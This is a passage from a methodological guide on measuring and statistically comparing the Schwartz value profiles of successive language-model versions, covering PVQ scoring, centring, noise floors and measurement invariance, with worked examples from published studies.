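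Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero, a model nearly always picks the most likely one. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used zero for PVQ-40, with one answer per item, to keep random variation out of the scores. But a single answer at zero does not show how close the probabilities of different ratings were. For example, the old version might answer 4 with a probability of 51% and 5 with a probability of 49%, while the new version has these probabilities reversed. At zero, the rating changes by a full point, although the models hardly differ. With repeated sampling at a higher temperature, the average rating changes by only 0.02. Repeated sampling therefore suits version comparisons better, although it requires more model calls. If one of the versions does not accept a temperature setting, both should run at their defaults.

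### One conversation or many

A person fills in the whole questionnaire in one sitting. Rozen and colleagues copied this by placing all 57 portraits in a single prompt, to test whether a model's answers within one conversation fit together as one person's would. This requires few model calls and lets the model use the response scale consistently. However, the answers are no longer independent. If a model rates the first few portraits low, it may keep giving low ratings, and one odd answer near the start can affect a large part of the profile.

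The alternative is to start a new conversation for each portrait, which prevents this kind of spread, confines a refusal to one item, and makes the order of the portraits irrelevant. But it is then less clear that the 57 answers describe a single respondent, and the model cannot adjust its use of the scale in light of the other portraits.

Rozen and colleagues used two Llama 3.1 models to compare how well asking the questions in a single prompt and asking them in sequence reproduced the human order of values. The method made a significant difference for the 70-billion-parameter model under the plainest prompt, but not for the 8-billion-parameter model under a prompt that told it which value to emphasise. Neither method was better overall. Separate conversations are probably the better default for comparing versions, because they give small differences fewer ways to grow. An analyst who prefers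 one conversation should shuffle the portraits, as Rahman and colleagues did for their human participants, and give both versions the same shuffled orders.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Some answers will contain no usable rating. The model may decline to compare itself with a person, or write a paragraph without choosing a number. The analyst should record these answers as missing, because filling the gap with the middle of the scale, or treating a refusal as "not like me at all", invents a rating. In the PVQ-21 documentation from GESIS, a German social science institute, "Don't know" is a separate category outside the six-point scale, and a model's refusal belongs outside the scale too.

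Missing answers can still distort a comparison. Suppose both versions rate two portraits for power at 2, and the old version rates the third at 5 while the new version refuses to rate it. The old version's average for power is 3 and the new version's is 2, so power appears to fall by a point even though the versions gave the same rating to every portrait they both rated. Scoring both versions only on the portraits they both rated avoids this. The refusal rate for each value should appear next to the scores, since readers may want to know if the new version has started refusing to rate itself on power.

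A comparison also needs a minimum number of valid answers for scoring. Chetvergov and colleagues report a result only if at least 80% of the answers in each of their four sets of situations were valid. In their test of whether ratings predict choices, 18 of the 35 configurations produced no usable data, and the ten that passed every check were all instruction-tuned models. Anyone comparing a base model with the assistant built from it should expect this problem. On PVQ-RR, the threshold should apply to each value separately, because a model that refuses all three portraits for one value has still answered 95% of the questionnaire but has no score for that value.

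### Running both versions in the same period

Even a dated snapshot can behave differently from one month to the next if the provider changes a safety filter or the software that runs the weights. Alternating requests between the two versions exposes both to the same conditions. This is possible only while the old version is available, so anyone who plans to track a model family should collect each version's profile before its developer withdraws it, and keep the raw answers.

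The same applies to any other model used in the measurement. In the value-conflicts study, GPT-4o turned the scenario templates into full stories and then scored the answers. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues describe an "original six-model cohort" that includes GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Max and Doubao-Seed-1.6. The other four of the ten models are the successors to these four. So each older version probably answered in one round of data collection and its successor in a later one. If the GPT-4o service changed between the two rounds, the change would affect all four version comparisons.

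### From ratings to centred scores

Scoring takes two steps. If the response scale runs backwards, as it does in the PVQ-21 that GESIS documents, the analyst first subtracts each rating from 7. The raw score for a value is then the average of the ratings for its portraits:

R(v) = (sum of the ratings for value v) ÷ (number of portraits rated for v)

The second step is centring, where M is the mean rating across all the portraits in the questionnaire:

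C(v) = R(v) − M

Rozen and colleagues scored their models in this way. Their scores cannot be compared with those from the 106-model study by Zhang and colleagues, which come from survey answers.

Centring removes differences in how respondents use the scale, but it may also remove real differences in their values. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, compared people's mean ratings in five samples with the first principal component, the weighted combination of value scores that captures the most variation between respondents. This component accounted for between 27% and 46% of the variation, and its correlation with the mean rating was at least 0.978 in every sample. In practice, centring therefore removes the largest single source of differences between people. Borg and Bardi argue that some of these differences are real, because a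 person who rates every value highly may be guided more by values in general.

For a language model, a low mean rating might reflect training that discourages the model from claiming to resemble anyone. Centring would hide a change in the mean rating between versions. Centring is still appropriate because the comparison is about priorities, but the mean rating also belongs in the report. Rahman and colleagues publish uncentred averages and changes in the mean rating alongside their centred scores. The scoring manual *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016) specifies which analyses should use centred values and which should not.

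Centring also makes the scores depend on each other. For example, a questionnaire might cover ten values with the same number of portraits for each, and the new version might give the same answers as the old one except on power, where its raw score is two points lower. The mean rating then falls by 0.2, so the centred score for power falls by 1.8 and each of the other nine rises by 0.2. A chart of centred scores would show benevolence rising, although both versions gave the same answer to every portrait about benevolence. The uncentred scores would show that only power changed.

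This effect does not change the order of values within a profile, because centring subtracts the same number from every score. However, a value can move up a rank without a change in its own rating if the rating of the value above it falls.

Centred scores add up to zero only if every value has the same weight in the mean. This is true of PVQ-RR, which has three portraits for each of its 19 values. PVQ-40 has six portraits for universalism and three for power, so universalism has twice the weight of power. Analysts can avoid this by subtracting the average of the ten value scores instead. They should calculate the mean the same way for both model versions.

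### Three measures of difference

The change per value is each value's new centred score minus its old one. It is the most informative measure and shows the direction of every change, but it gives 10 or 19 numbers with no overall summary. With so many numbers, one may look large by chance.

Spearman's rank correlation compares only the two orders. If D is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values, then, as long as no scores tie:

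ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of D²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones. Swapping two neighbours in otherwise identical rankings lowers it by 0.012 with ten values but by less than 0.002 with 19, so correlations from ten-value and 19-value profiles are not comparable. The correlation ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so it stays the same when a value's score falls a long way without passing another, but can change when a tiny shift reverses two nearly equal scores. Ties make it even less informative. When Rozen and colleagues had GPT-4 answer under people's names at temperature zero, six of the 19 values had the same average score of 0.66, so the order of those six carries no information.

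Euclidean distance combines all the changes into one number. The analyst squares the change for each value, adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum. The distance reflects changes that leave the ranking intact, but it doesn't show which values moved or in which direction. One large change can produce the same distance as several small ones. The distance also tends to grow with the number of values, and it depends on how the analyst centred the scores. In the comparison of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6, the choice of centring changes the distance by a factor of about two.

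### GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6

The value-conflicts study includes two OpenAI versions, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Under its neutral prompt, a model reads a dilemma and says what the people in it should do and why. GPT-4o then rates the answer from 1 to 6 on each of the two conflicting values, based on how closely the answer's author resembles someone for whom that value is a guiding principle. Each score averages 30 or 45 ratings, depending on how many dilemmas involve the value. In the table below, the first three columns of numbers come from the published scores. The last column shows the change between versions after subtracting each version's average across the ten values.

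| Value | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.6 | Change | Change after recentring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 2.10 | 1.98 | −0.12 | +0.105 |
| Universalism | 1.90 | 1.75 | −0.15 | +0.075 |
| Benevolence | 1.87 | 1.88 | +0.01 | +0.235 |
| Conformity | 1.47 | 1.24 | −0.23 | −0.005 |
| Self-direction | 1.38 | 1.13 | −0.25 | −0.025 |
| Tradition | 1.07 | 0.60 | −0.47 | −0.245 |
| Achievement | −0.47 | −0.88 | −0.41 | −0.185 |
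| Stimulation | −1.02 | −1.12 | −0.10 | +0.125 |
| Hedonism | −1.50 | −1.75 | −0.25 | −0.025 |
| Power | −1.67 | −1.95 | −0.28 | −0.055 |

Only universalism and benevolence swap places, so the rank correlation is 0.988. The largest change in the published scores is the fall in tradition, which doesn't affect the ranking because tradition started more than a point and a half above achievement, the next value down.

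The swap is weak evidence. In GPT-5.2's profile, universalism leads benevolence by 0.03, and each score averages 30 ratings, so the lead amounts to one point on a single rating. The dilemmas also pit each of these values only against power or achievement, never against each other, so their order depends on comparing ratings from two different groups of stories.

Nine of the ten published value scores fell from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, but these drops cannot be read as changes in relative priority because the scores were centred on the wrong mean. The ten scores should average zero for each model, but they average 0.513 for GPT-5.2 and 0.288 for GPT-5.6. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues subtracted each model's mean over all 2,880 ratings in the experiment, of which only 360 came from neutral prompts. The rest came from prompts that assigned the model a role, put it under pressure to decide, or invited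 it to praise or criticise a value. The average drop of 0.225 could mean that GPT-5.6's neutral answers received lower ratings or that its answers to the other prompts received higher ones, and the centred scores cannot show which.

In some of their other analyses, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also subtract the average of the ten values, and the last column of the table does the same. This increases the rise in benevolence from 0.01 to 0.235, nearly as large as the fall in tradition. The Euclidean distance between the two versions drops from 0.83 to 0.43, so much of the apparent difference was a shift common to all ten values. The remaining differences partly fit Schwartz's circle, since benevolence and universalism rise while achievement and power, on the opposite side, fall. However, security rises and tradition falls, so the conservation values do not move together.

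A second table in the same study also ranks GPT-5.2's values under neutral prompting, but it reverses two pairs from the table above, placing self-direction above conformity and power above hedonism. The rank correlation between these two rankings of the same model version is 0.976, lower than the correlation between GPT-5.2 and its successor. The tables may use different runs or different averaging. Until the reason is clear, a single swap between versions should not count as a finding.

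### Three other pairs, and the effect of a role

The study contains three more pairs of older and newer models from the same developer. The table gives the rank correlation for each pair, followed by the distance before and after recentring. The last column shows the average gap between a value's score when the prompt assigns the model a role that favours that value (Pro) and its score when the role favours the opposing value (Con), first for the older version and then for the newer one.

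| Pair | Rank correlation | Distance, published scores | Distance, recentred | Average Pro–Con gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.988 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 1.93, 1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.000 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 2.62, 3.49 |
| Qwen3-Max, Qwen3.7-Max | 0.952 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 2.76, 3.15 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 0.982 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 2.59, 1.24 |

The two DeepSeek versions rank all ten values in the same order. A report based on rankings would show no change at DeepSeek and a change at OpenAI, even though the recentred distances are fairly similar. In the DeepSeek pair, benevolence rose by 0.21 after recentring and power fell by 0.19. Benevolence was already ranked highest and power lowest, so these shifts could not change their ranks.

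High rank correlations are also common between unrelated models. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 come from different companies, but their neutral rankings correlate at 0.90, partly because both put hedonism and power last. A correlation above 0.9 between two versions is therefore weak evidence of continuity. The recentred distance between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 is 0.99, and Qwen3.7-Max is almost as far from its own predecessor. Between the two Qwen versions, achievement, conformity and security rose by 0.33 to 0.46, while universalism and tradition fell by similar amounts. The Doubao result is harder to interpret because the name "Lite" suggests that the newer model belongs to a smaller or cheaper tier.

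Assigning a role affects the scores much more than changing the version does. In the dilemma about regional dominance, the roles are a strategist who wants to maximise state power and an environmentalist. For GPT-5.2, Pro and Con scores differ by an average of 1.93 points, while the average absolute change in published scores from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 is 0.23 points. Benevolence, which barely changed between the two versions, drops from 1.87 to 0.20 when GPT-5.2 plays a character who favours the opposing value. A more forceful prompt, which told the model that a single value governed its entire worldview, moved that value to first place in all 20 trials, ten with GPT-5.2 and ten with Qwen3-Max.

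Large effects are expected when a prompt asks a model to argue for one side, so differences between versions still matter. But these effects mean that if only one version is given a system prompt, the prompt could easily have a larger effect than the difference the analyst is trying to measure.

The Pro–Con gaps also show differences between versions that the neutral profiles miss. Centring cannot affect a gap, because both of its scores come from the same model. The gap shrank by about a third from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 and grew by about a third from DeepSeek-V3.2 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two DeepSeek versions have identical neutral rankings, but the newer one follows an assigned role much further. When playing a character opposed to universalism, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored −0.81 for that value and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored −2.04.

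## Separating a shift from measurement noise

Two profiles of the same model version are rarely identical. For example, the two published rankings of GPT-5.2 differ. Before calling a difference between versions a shift, an analyst needs to estimate the noise floor, which is the difference to expect between two profiles of an unchanged model. The estimate depends on which conditions the analyst varies.

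### Where the variation comes from

| Source of variation | How to estimate it with one version | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Send the same prompt many times | More repetitions |
| Wording | Paraphrase the instructions | More paraphrases |
| Option order | Shuffle the answer options | Using every order equally often |
| Conversation context | Ask the questions after chats on unrelated topics | More topics |
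| Choice of items | Leave out or replace portraits for the same value | More portraits per value |
| Silent changes to a hosted model | Repeat the questionnaire on different days | Testing both versions in the same period |

Companies often update commercial models without telling users, as Aksoy, Weber and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, therefore recommends that researchers question hosted models repeatedly, for example daily or weekly. A local copy of an open model is a useful control because nobody can alter its weights unnoticed. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses this design, running the same prompts repeatedly on one hosted and one local model.

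Using a language model as a judge adds another source of error. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of value conflicts with those of three students on 150 answers. Its ratings correlated with the students' at 0.75, about as well as the students' ratings correlated with each other (0.76). But all 150 answers came from the six original models, so the check did not cover GPT-5.6 or the other three successors.

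### Why more repetitions stop helping

Suppose an analyst writes K wordings of the instructions and runs each one R times. Let s be the standard deviation of a value's score when the same prompt is repeated, and w the standard deviation between wordings. The standard error of the average score, which is the typical size of its error, is then:

SE = √(s² ÷ (K × R) + w² ÷ K)

R appears only in the first term, so running each wording more times doesn't reduce the second. With illustrative values of s = 0.5 and w = 0.2, two wordings run 1,000 times each give a standard error of 0.14. Twenty wordings run ten times each give 0.06, with a tenth of the model calls. Option orders, conversation topics and portraits each add a term like the second one. To shrink the term for option orders, for example, the analyst has to use more option orders.

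Rozen and colleagues ran each model 300 times in total across five prompts to test how different instructions affect the answers. Their results give little indication of how much paraphrasing a single instruction would matter. The 106-model study by Zhang and colleagues scored answer probabilities, which has the same effect as repeating each question infinitely many times. But its 31.8 million queries all used one fixed set of questions, so we cannot tell from them how the results would differ with another set.

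Some of this variation cancels out in a comparison of versions. If a wording raises the security score by 0.2 in both, the difference between them stays the same. But the difference changes if a prompt affects one version more than the other. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues included a prompt that warned of total systemic failure and demanded an immediate, binding choice. It raised the relative priority of security by 0.28 for GPT-5.2 but by only 0.07 for GPT-5.6. After recentring, security was 0.105 higher in the newer version under the neutral prompt, but 0.104 lower under the pressure prompt. An analyst who used only one of these prompts would find either a rise or a fall, depending on which one they used.

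### How unrelated conversations alter PVQ profiles

*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this problem, gave PVQ-40 to 21 models after short conversations unrelated to values. A second copy of each model played a human user and opened by asking for a joke, a poem, a grammar check or a fact about the Battle of Hastings, or by making a chess move. After three more messages, the researchers presented each portrait separately and took the most probable answer, which removed random sampling from the ratings but not from the conversations.

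The researchers calculated two kinds of stability. Ipsative stability is the correlation between one respondent's rankings of the ten values after conversations on two different topics. Rank-order stability is how well several respondents keep their order on one value, for example whether Gandalf still scores higher than Gollum on benevolence after a different conversation. To measure this, the researchers told the models to play 60 characters from Tolkien's books. The table gives both figures for some of the more stable models, with results from two long-term studies of people for comparison.

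| Respondents | Ipsative stability | Rank-order stability |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, compressed to 4 bits | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| People, from age 10 to 12 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| People, from age 20 to 28 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

All the models were less stable than people when they played characters, even though the people were measured two or eight years apart and the models only after a change of conversation topic. Rank-order stability was higher when the models played real people, at 0.50 for Mixtral and 0.46 for Qwen-72B, but still below the human figures. The high ipsative figures do not show that Mixtral is as steady as a person, because the comparison strongly favours the models.

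Ipsative stability is the more relevant of the two for comparing versions. Llama-2-70b-chat scored 0.47, so two of its profiles could correlate that weakly just because one questionnaire came after a joke and the other after a chess move. The models tested date from 2023 or early 2024, and current ones may be much more stable. Starting every questionnaire in an empty conversation removes this source of noise, but the results then apply only to empty conversations.

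The amount of noise can also change between versions. Kovač and colleagues found a slight but consistent drop in stability from the November 2023 release of GPT-3.5 to the January 2024 release. With Tolkien's characters, rank-order stability fell from 0.20 to 0.15. In contrast, version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct was far more stable than version 0.1. A noise estimate from the old version may therefore be wrong for the new one.

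### Retests and reworded dilemmas

*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026) separates repetition from framing on a much larger scale. Lee uses "Authority Stack" to mean the values, types of evidence and sources that a model favours. The study collected 366,120 forced choices from eight models at temperature zero. About 113,400 were choices between values in the main run, and most of the rest concerned evidence and sources.

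Each prompt named two competing values, a professional field, a level of severity and a deadline. The model had to invent a dilemma that fitted them and choose a side. Lee ran each combination five times, with a new story each time, and retested some prompts after three to four weeks. On the retest, 91.7% to 98.6% of choices were the same, depending on the model. All five stories led to the same choice for only 57.4% to 69.2% of combinations. Lee concludes that the models' choices vary mainly because of framing and much less because of random noise.

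The two ranges exaggerate the contrast, because five choices have more chances to disagree than two. If a choice varies independently from run to run, the retest figures imply that at least 80% to 96% of groups of five would agree completely, still well above 69.2%. The stories therefore probably did matter. However, the models wrote new dilemmas each time, so Lee's measure of framing reflects changes in both wording and item.

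Lee also treats the agreement of at least three of the five choices in every case as evidence of stable preferences, but with only two options, at least three must always agree. The dates also leave no time for a retest three weeks later, because Lee accessed two of the eight models on 9 and 10 April and describes the results as a snapshot that ended on 10 April. Outsiders cannot easily check the details because Lee's organisation does not publish the scenarios.

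The large number of choices in Lee's study can make its confidence intervals too reassuring. Each value's win rate, the share of its contests that it won, is based on 2,835 choices and has an interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points either side. Lee takes this to confirm that each model's order of universalism and security is robust. But the choices come from only nine pairings per value, in groups of five closely related dilemmas, so they are far from independent. Choices between security and universalism, the two contenders for first place, were also among the least consistent.

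The mix of scenarios affects the ranking too. Security ranked second overall for Claude Haiku 4.5, with a win rate of 77.7%, compared with 64.3% for self-direction. In healthcare dilemmas the two swapped places, with self-direction at 72.8% and security at 68.4%. A new version tested on a larger share of healthcare dilemmas could therefore appear to have changed its priorities even if it hadn't.

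Strict paraphrases may have smaller effects. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, tested GPT-4o and several open models of at least 34 billion parameters on about 8,000 questions. Across paraphrases of a question, the models were about as consistent as the people who answered the same survey. The researchers had checked the English paraphrases and removed the few that changed the meaning, whereas Lee's models wrote a new story each time. Moore and colleagues found that models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia, so an average over all questions may understate the noise for the values that are hardest to rank.

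### Building a noise floor

The most direct way to estimate the noise floor is to compare the old version with itself under conditions that vary as much as they might between two studies. The procedure could run as follows:

1. Prepare 40 conditions, each combining a wording, an option order and a conversation topic, and collect answers from both versions under all of them over several days.
2. Divide the old version's 40 conditions at random into two sets of 20. Score a profile from each set and record the change in each value, the rank correlation and the distance between the two profiles.
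3. Repeat the division 1,000 times, which gives the range of differences to expect from an unchanged model.
4. Do the same with the new version, in case its answers are noisier.
5. Compare the old version with the new one, again using 20 conditions for each, and see how often the self-comparisons produce a difference at least as large.

The random draws should pick whole conditions rather than individual answers. Wording affects all the answers given to it, so drawing answers individually would underestimate the noise. The sets also need to be the same size in every comparison. Profiles from all 40 conditions have less noise than profiles from 20, so judging them against the 20-condition noise floor could hide a real shift.

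If both versions answered under the same conditions, a swap test makes better use of the pairing. For each condition, the analyst randomly labels one version's answers "old" and the other's "new", then recalculates the difference between the profiles. If the versions do not differ, the labels are interchangeable, and the actual difference should be similar to those from random labelling. With six wordings, there are only 32 distinct relabellings (64 counting mirror images), so the smallest possible p-value, the probability of a difference this large by chance, is about 3%. That is too high when testing ten values at once, but nine wordings would be enough.

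Neither method accounts for the choice of items, since every profile uses the same portraits. Resampling the portraits helps little with the PVQ-RR, because each value has only three, which allow just ten different combinations when drawn with replacement. Leaving out one portrait at a time is more informative. If universalism–nature rises only when one particular portrait is included, the shift reflects a change in the rating of that portrait.

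### A no-drift reference for four model families

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared model generations with a simulated reference in which nothing changes. They tested three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on five benchmarks covering truthfulness, fairness and safety. Each model answered 200 fixed questions per benchmark under three prompt templates. These benchmarks do not measure Schwartz values, but separating a shift from measurement noise is the same statistical problem in both cases.

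Scores changed by an average of 8.00 percentage points between successive generations, ignoring direction. This average would be above zero even without real change, because random errors in either direction count as positive. To estimate how large the average would be from noise alone, Fan and colleagues pooled the three generations' results for each model family, benchmark and template, then simulated every generation's scores from the pooled success rate. Across 5,000 simulations, the average change was 2.22 points, and only one simulation in a thousand exceeded 3.30.

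A hand calculation gives a value close to the 2.22. A score near 57% on 200 independent questions has a standard error of 3.5 points. Averaging over three templates reduces the standard error to 2.0, and taking the difference between two generations raises it to 2.9. The average absolute size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 times its standard error, or 2.3 points here.

This calculation wrongly treats every answer as independent. All generations answered the same questions, so the effect of an easy or hard set partly cancels in the difference, and the reference overstates the noise. But the three templates also put the same questions to the same model, so their errors tend to be correlated and averaging removes less of them, which makes the reference too low. Fan and colleagues acknowledge both problems and report the drift as 3.6 times the reference, without claiming a significance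 test. In the extreme case, where errors are identical across all three templates, the reference would rise to about 3.8 points. The observed drift would still be twice that, so the general finding seems to hold.

The reference also omits some kinds of noise. The models always chose the most probable token, so rerunning one on the same questions should return almost the same score. The simulation therefore describes the uncertainty from drawing a different 200 questions, not from repeating the test. It does not cover other prompt templates. A properly paired comparison would also require the answers to individual questions, which the researchers did not keep.

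An average over 40 changes is also a poor guide to any one of them. On the truthfulness benchmark, Mistral's score went from 50.8% to 51.2% and then to 50.0%, all well within the noise, but Qwen's fell from 51.3% to 24.7% between its second and third generations. Comparing a family's value profiles likewise requires a separate noise estimate for each value and each pair of versions.

### GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 with an assumed standard error

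Zhang, Xiao and colleagues give no standard errors for the scores of individual models, so the following calculation assumes that every score has a standard error of 0.10 and that all the errors are independent.

Universalism scored 0.03 above benevolence in GPT-5.2 and 0.13 below it in GPT-5.6, so the gap changed by 0.16. This change is calculated from four scores, each with a standard error of 0.10, so its own standard error is √(4 × 0.10²) = 0.20 and z = 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8. If the model had not changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would appear about 42% of the time, so the change in order could easily be noise.

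Tradition's fall of 0.47 is the difference between two scores, each with a standard error of 0.10, so the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.10²) = 0.14. This gives z = 3.3 and a p-value of about 0.0009. Even if no value had really changed, ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of producing at least one result below the usual 5% threshold. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.005. Tradition still passes, as does achievement, which fell by 0.41 (z = 2.9). Neither would pass if the true standard error of each score were 0.12 instead of 0.10.

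These tests use the published scores. After recentring, tradition falls by 0.245 (standard error 0.13, z = 1.8), and none of the ten recentred changes is significant after the correction. So under these assumptions, tradition's score fell, but there is no good evidence that it lost priority relative to the other values.

The overall distance between the two profiles supports the same conclusion. With a standard error of 0.10 per score, two recentred profiles of an unchanged model would typically be about 0.42 apart, and the actual distance is 0.43. Noise alone would produce a distance above 0.58 one time in twenty. The DeepSeek pair (0.35) is well below that threshold, the Doubao pair (0.59) is borderline, and only the Qwen pair (0.93) clearly exceeds it.

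A standard error of 0.10 would be realistic if the 45 ratings behind tradition's score were independent and had a standard deviation of 0.7. But the ratings come from nine scenario templates with five stories each, and stories about the same conflict probably receive similar ratings. If ratings within a template correlated at 0.5, the standard error would be 0.18.

Shared prompts work in the opposite direction. Both versions responded to the same templates, so a template that draws out strong support for tradition probably raises both scores. If a and b are the two standard errors and r is the correlation between the errors, then:

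SE of the change = √(a² + b² − 2 × r × a × b)

With a correlation of r = 0.5 and standard errors of 0.10, the standard error of tradition's change falls from 0.14 to 0.10, and z for the published scores rises from 3.3 to 4.7. The same correlation would raise z for the swap of universalism and benevolence only to 1.1. The correlation would have to exceed 0.83 for the swap to reach even the uncorrected 5% threshold.

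The analyst can avoid guessing at r by working with differences, which for tradition means subtracting the old version's average from the new one's in each of the nine templates. The standard deviation of these nine differences, divided by three, is the standard error of the change, and it allows for the similar stories and the shared templates. With so few differences, the threshold for ten tests rises from 2.8 standard errors to 3.8. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could replace the assumed figure this way.

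### Reporting ranks with their uncertainty

To show how secure each rank is, the analyst can draw the conditions or templates at random with replacement, score a new profile, and repeat this a few thousand times. The analyst can then report the share of resamples in which one value outranks another. The table shows what this share would be for some pairs of values, again assuming independent errors with a standard error of 0.10.

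| Order | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Security above universalism | 92% | 95% |
| Security above benevolence | 95% | 76% |
| Universalism above benevolence | 58% | 18% |
| Conformity above self-direction | 74% | 78% |
| Tradition above achievement | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Hedonism above power | 89% | 92% |

A share near 50% means the data do not establish which value ranks higher. GPT-5.2's second published ranking reversed two orders from the first: conformity no longer ranked above self-direction, and hedonism no longer ranked above power. Neither original order is certain in the table, so these reversals are unsurprising.

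Universalism leads benevolence in 58% of resamples for GPT-5.2 and 18% for GPT-5.6, but each figure describes only one version. To judge whether the two values swapped places, the analyst should resample both versions together and count how often universalism leads in GPT-5.2 and benevolence leads in GPT-5.6. This happens in 48% of resamples, compared with the 25% expected if the values were exactly tied in both versions. A fair report would list universalism and benevolence as tied in GPT-5.2 and say that benevolence may have moved ahead in GPT-5.6.

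## Checking that the questionnaire measures the same thing in both versions

A shift can exceed the noise floor even if a model's priorities have not changed. Suppose a new version scores half a point lower on tradition than the old one every time an analyst runs PVQ-RR. The new version may give tradition a lower priority, choose low ratings more readily, or interpret the portraits of traditional people differently. Repeating the questionnaire can't separate these explanations, because each would produce the same drop every time.

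Measurement invariance rules out the alternatives. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) defines it for groups of people: if we know how strongly someone holds a trait, knowing their group should tell us nothing more about how they will answer. Similarly, two model versions that value power equally should give the same ratings to the portraits that measure power, apart from random variation. The definition assumes that respondents have the trait. If models have no priorities in Schwartz's sense, an analyst can compare only the ratings themselves.

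### Why the standard tests need many respondents

Psychologists usually test invariance with a simple model of how each rating comes about:

rating = intercept + loading × importance + random error

The loading is how much the rating rises as the value becomes more important to the respondent. The intercept is the rating the respondent would give if the value's importance were zero. Researchers then test three increasingly strict conditions. Configural invariance requires that the same items measure each value in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well.

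Comparing average scores requires scalar invariance. For example, power might have an importance of 2 for both versions, with a loading of 1. If the old version's intercept is 1, it rates the portraits for power at 3. If post-training taught the new version to deny any wish for control, its intercept might be 0 and its rating 2. The score for power would then drop by one point even though its importance had not changed.

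*A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) is a typical example with human respondents, comparing English and Chinese versions of a questionnaire about how empathetic people find a technology. The comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.974 for the configural model, 0.971 when the loadings were held equal, and 0.964 when the intercepts were held equal too. Both drops are within the commonly accepted limit of 0.01 per step, so the averages from the two versions were reasonably comparable.

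Similar evidence exists for the PVQ, but only for people. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites two studies that found metric invariance (equal loadings) across countries for the short form used in the European Social Survey. With equal loadings, researchers can compare how values correlate with other variables across countries, but they can't compare average scores.

Researchers estimate loadings from differences between people. People who rate one power portrait highly tend to rate the other power portraits highly too, and several hundred respondents per group are usually enough to measure this. Two model versions are only two respondents, and running each one 1,000 times doesn't add more. The 1,000 questionnaires from each version differ because of random sampling or wording, not because the respondents hold different values. A factor analysis of these runs would show which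 of these variations tend to occur together.

Sometimes a model's answers hardly vary, which leaves little to analyse. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rank 140 moral statements ten times at each of two temperatures. Some models gave nearly the same ranking every time. The researchers treat a structure as undefined if the rankings vary too little to estimate it.

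With repeated runs, an analyst can still measure each portrait's average rating precisely and check whether a value's portraits moved together or a single one caused the shift. But this check misses any bias that affects all of a value's portraits equally, such as a trained tendency not to express any wish for power.

### Making one model answer as many people

Having a model play different people can make the respondents more varied. Rozen and colleagues did this to find out whether the values in a model's answers correlate in the same circular pattern as people's. They ran the PVQ-RR 300 times under each of five prompts and calculated the correlations between all 19 values. They plotted the values as points on a plane, with strongly correlated values close together, and measured how far the points were from their positions in human data.

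The table shows the range of results across six models and two temperatures. A smaller number means a closer match to the human pattern.

| Prompt | Sum of squared differences from the human map |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire instructions only | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Answer as a person with a given age, gender, job and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Answer as a person with a given name | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Answer as a persona that the model has written | 0.22 to 0.58 |
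| Answer as a person who prizes one value ("Value Anchor") | 0.10 to 0.23 |

When the models were given only the questionnaire instructions, their answers barely varied between runs, and they rated portraits of the same value inconsistently. GPT-4 also ranked the values very differently from people. It put conformity–rules first and benevolence–caring 18th, while people on average put conformity–rules 16th and benevolence–caring first.

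The Value Anchor prompt names a single goal, such as obeying all rules and laws. The models rated that value highest, its neighbours on the circle nearly as high and the opposite values lowest. Rozen and colleagues suggest that the models have an implicit understanding of how human values fit together. That seems right, but understanding this structure is different from having it when no role is assigned. The researchers created the variation by choosing 19 anchors, and a model that has learned the theory well could reproduce the circle without any priorities of its own.

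An anchor prompt is therefore more useful as a test of comprehension. If both versions play a person who prizes rules and only one raises its rating for tradition, the portraits probably work differently in the two versions. The size of the response is harder to interpret. For example, the gap between favourable and opposing roles is smaller in GPT-5.6 than in GPT-5.2, which could mean weaker loadings or less willingness to follow a role.

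### Different use of the scale

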